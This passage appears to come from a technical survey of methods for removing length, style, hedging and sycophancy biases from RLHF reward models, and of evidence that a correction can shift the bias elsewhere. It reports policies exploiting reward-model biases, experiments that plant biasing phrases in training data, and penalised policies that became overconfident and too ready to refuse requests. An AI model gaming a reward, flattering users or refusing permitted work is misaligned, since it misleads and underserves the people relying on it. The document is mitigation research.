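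An ensemble scores every answer with several reward models and combines the results. Suppose the basil answer with thirty headings scores 3.5 under one reward model but 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5 under four others. Its average is 1.0, so it loses to answer A if all five models score A near 2. The average works here because only one model badly overrated the headings. A more cautious developer can use the lowest of the five scores, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested cautious combinations of this kind and found that they helped.

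Combining the scores of several reward models doesn't correct a bias they all share, such as overrating headings. *Helping or Herding?* (2024), by Eisenstein and colleagues, found this limit in practice. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a language-model judge rated the answers chosen by ensembles clearly above those chosen by single reward models, but the ensembles still favoured longer summaries. The models in an ensemble learn from the same preferences, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of using a panel of judges.

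### Separating quality from length in training

The simplest change to training is to balance the data so that longer answers are not chosen more often. *A Long Way to Go* tried this. On general questions, it reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, little better than guessing. Another team later used the same method and dataset and measured a drop of only 3.2 points, so it is uncertain how much accuracy the method loses.

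ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two scalar heads. Training pushes the first head's output to track answer length and the second's to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the first head and scores answers with the second. This removed nearly all of the score's correlation with length with little loss of accuracy, and policies trained on the score did better than those trained with ordinary reward models at the same answer length.

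Later comparisons were less favourable to ODIN. In one, an ODIN policy won 28 per cent of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31 per cent, although its answers were about a fifth shorter. The same researchers got a better result by keeping the length head and weighting it according to the prompt. Their policy won 37 per cent and lost 28 per cent, also with shorter answers. Discarding the length head entirely may therefore lose useful information.

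Li and colleagues proposed a more general method in December 2025. They add a small classifier that looks at the difference between the two answers' hidden states, $\Delta h$, and tries to tell whether the chosen answer is the longer one. The reward model learns to predict preferences while making this classifier fail:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\, I(\Delta h;\, b)$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, $b$ is the label "longer" or "shorter", and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much information the hidden states contain about the label. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also captures nonlinear relations.

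Mutual information is hard to calculate exactly, so the method estimates an upper limit. It takes the average log probability the classifier gives the true labels and subtracts the average it gives labels taken from other pairs. If half the chosen answers are longer and the classifier always gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the estimate is 1.10. If the classifier can only guess, the estimate is zero.

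The correction reduced length bias only slightly. On RM-Bench, the correlation between score and length was 0.468, compared with 0.533 for an ordinary reward model. Policies trained with the correction improved more. One trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 66.2 per cent on nine tests, compared with 63.3 for a policy trained with a public Skywork reward model and 61.4 for one trained with a fixed length penalty. Three of the nine tests accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the lead over the Skywork policy.

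Li and colleagues also planted biases in the training data. In one experiment they put "Yes, you are right." in front of answers in 40 per cent of the data, and in 70 per cent of those cases the answer with the phrase was the chosen one. They then added the phrase to the worse answers in a test set. An ordinary reward model picked the better answer 82.6 per cent of the time, and the corrected model did so 88.6 per cent of the time.

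In another experiment, a bold or list version of an answer was falsely marked as better than an identical plain one in about 2 per cent of the training pairs. These pairs made an ordinary reward model choose bold text in 89.0 per cent of comparisons and lists in 92.5 per cent. The correction brought both close to 50 per cent. It also raised accuracy in three of RewardBench's four categories, but lowered it from 98.3 to 93.0 per cent in the other. These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew exactly which phrase or format to target, whereas real flattery rarely uses a fixed phrase.

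### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so some methods correct the scores afterwards. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every character or token. Post-hoc reward calibration fits a curve of score against length and subtracts the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score.

In April 2026, Shinoda and colleagues proposed CIRM, a correction made inside the model. They measured five features of answers in 500 RewardBench examples: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the question. They found the neurons (single numbers inside the model's layers) whose values rose or fell most closely with each feature. When the model scores an answer, CIRM replaces each of these neurons' values with that neuron's median. The neurons then have the same values for every answer, so they can't contribute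 to the gap between two answers' scores.

The table shows the accuracy of FsfairX on RM-Bench with each correction. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Post-hoc calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

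Post-hoc calibration replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones, a change that can't be seen in the average. CIRM avoided this mainly because it altered fewer than 0.1 per cent of FsfairX's neurons. In a smaller reward model, GRM-Gemma2-2B, it altered 1.7 per cent of neurons and had a modest effect. When that model labelled new preference pairs, the longer answer won in 51.7 per cent of them, down from 54.9 per cent.

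Shinoda and colleagues trained policies on such labels with direct preference optimisation. With labels from GRM-Gemma2-2B, CIRM raised a Llama 3 policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 47.5 to 50.1 per cent, slightly above the 49.6 per cent with labels from the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. With labels from FsfairX, CIRM raised the rate from 49.7 to 51.2 per cent. Less length bias can't explain this second gain, because FsfairX favoured longer answers as often as before, and the gain may be chance. The length penalty shortened answers much more but lowered the win rate in both cases. Its policies did better when the benchmark adjusted for length.

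### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues correct only the final hidden state. To remove length bias, they record the hidden state at the end of each short and each padded correct solution from their length test. Subtracting the short solutions' average from the padded solutions' average gives a direction, which they scale to length 1 and call $p$. The next step removes the part of a new answer's hidden state $h$ that lies along $p$:

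$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1, which removes this part completely. The reward model's ordinary head then scores $h'$ instead of $h$.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the averages are $(4, 5)$ for padded solutions and $(1, 1)$ for short ones. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the head's weights are $w = (1.0, 0.5)$ with no constant, a short, correct answer with hidden state $(2, 0)$ scores 2.0, while a long, wrong one with hidden state $(2, 3)$ scores 3.5.

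For the long answer, $p \cdot h = 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6$. Subtracting $3.6 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ leaves $(-0.16, 0.12)$, which scores −0.1. For the short answer, $p \cdot h = 1.2$, and subtracting $1.2 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ leaves $(1.28, -0.96)$, which scores 0.8, so the correct answer now scores higher.

With a linear head, the correction amounts to replacing the weights $w$ with $w - (w \cdot p)\,p$, or $(0.4, -0.3)$ in the example, so it adds no computation when the model scores answers. A difference of 1 in the first number now changes the score by 0.4 instead of 1.0. The risk is that if this number contains real information about quality, the correction removes most of its effect along with the length bias.

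The projection narrowed the gap in scores between padded and short solutions, both in models that favoured length and in models that penalised it. On RewardBench 2, the DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five reward models fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent, both when Fein and colleagues corrected only length and when they also corrected hedging and option order.

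Lamparth and colleagues also used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model. On AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, the answers picked by the three corrected Skywork models beat those picked by the uncorrected versions 51.5 to 51.8 per cent of the time. The rate was 54.4 per cent for the DeBERTa model and 46.2 per cent for the Ai2 model. On maths problems, DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent, while the other four models' accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Modern reward models therefore gained little from the correction, and one got worse on AlpacaEval.

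The hedging direction came from pairs of answers with and without the hedging phrase. Removing this direction reduced the penalty on hedged answers in all five models. The corrected models still tended to score plain wording higher on questions they could answer, but scored hedged wording higher on questions they got wrong.

A related correction for stated confidence needed tuning. At full strength, it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama-based one. At half strength, the correlation in the Llama-based model stayed at 0.35. The projection significantly reduced the variation due to option order in three of the five models.

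The method did not work reliably for sycophancy, because the direction that separates agreement from disagreement also contains useful information. Fein and colleagues expect it to work poorly on the preference for particular models' styles too, since style is mixed up with content and the effect of style depends on the prompt.

### When one bias replaces another

The main objection to repairs such as projection is that if a correction removes the reward for one surface feature, training may push the policy towards another feature that tends to occur with it. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

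One study trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a Skywork-Reward-V2 model and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the score for every 100 tokens. It used three values of $\lambda$ and four random seeds for each.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
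| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

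Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. Hedging takes extra words, and reward models tend to penalise it anyway. But 15 of the 19 points by which the gap between confidence and accuracy grew came from lower accuracy, and they didn't test whether confident answers earned higher scores in this experiment. The penalty may simply have made the policy's open-ended answers worse in a way that wouldn't show up on MMLU, which needs only a single letter.

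The experiment shows that a length penalty can do this kind of harm, but not how often. It used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. At $\lambda = 8$ the 95 per cent interval for accuracy on open questions ran from 29 to 52 per cent, and the smaller drop at $\lambda = 4$ could be chance. The strongest penalty was also severe. A hundred extra tokens lowered the score by 8 points, more than the average gap of 6.4 that Nadaf measured between better and worse answers with an earlier Skywork model, although the two models' scales may differ.

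Other results suggest that the harm depends on the method. The policy trained with Li and colleagues' corrected reward model gave shorter answers and scored 55.9 per cent on TriviaQA, compared with 49.0 for the Skywork policy. They did not measure confidence, so they could have missed a change in it. When another team penalised length, quality still declined late in training, and the policies became too ready to refuse requests. The team gave examples of this but did not measure how these policies compared with ones trained without the penalty.

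### Why a fixed test can't settle it

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that such a test can't always show whether the correction removed a bias or displaced it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on what the policy tends to write, which the fixed answers may not reflect.

Their proof uses a reward model that adds up length, confidence and real quality, and a correction that removes length from the sum. The reward model, the correction and the test answers are always the same, so every test score is the same too. Only the starting policy varies. Removing length from the reward changes the average of any other feature by

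$$-\frac{\text{its correlation with length in the starting policy's answers}}{\beta}$$

when every feature has a spread of 1. The table gives a version of their example with $\beta$ at 1.

| Outcome | Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias removed | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Bias displaced, but quality rises | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
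| Bias displaced, and quality falls | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The second and third columns are correlations in the starting policy's answers. Removing the reward for length improves quality if longer answers tend to be worse and lowers it if they tend to be better.

The proof shows that a fixed test can fail, not that it usually does. It also assumes that the test answers differ from what the starting policy writes. If the answers do come from that policy, a developer can reweight them to estimate how training will change the policy, although the estimate is poor when training favours answers that the policy rarely wrote before. The proof also counts any change in another unwanted feature as displacement, even a decrease.

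Measuring length bias across all prompts together can give a misleading picture of post-hoc calibration. By that measure, calibration reduced the average correlation between score and length in five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. One Skywork model went from slightly favouring longer answers (0.09) to favouring shorter ones (−0.23). The Ai2 model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

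### What would count as evidence

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias, including ODIN, their own projection and the method of Li and colleagues. None reported enough to establish that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. Twelve others reported better policies but did not track enough of the features they weren't trying to change. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. Most of these methods may still work, because the review mostly found missing evidence rather than failures, and it applied a standard that most of the works predate.

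To meet that standard, developers must use the corrected reward model, either for best-of-n selection or in a short reinforcement-learning run, and compare the resulting answers with those from the uncorrected model. They should measure the answers' quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria. They should also measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy, no matter which of these the correction targets. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with starting policies from at least two model families.

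They also recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after the correction. A correction that narrows the spread acts like a stronger KL penalty, so the policy may change simply because it stays closer to its starting point.

If quality falls, the developer can try weaker versions of the correction. If a partial correction does better than none, the full one was too strong, but if no strength helps, the correction has probably removed something people valued. These tests require far more resources than scoring a fixed benchmark, and they can detect that a bias has moved to another feature only if the developer measures that feature.
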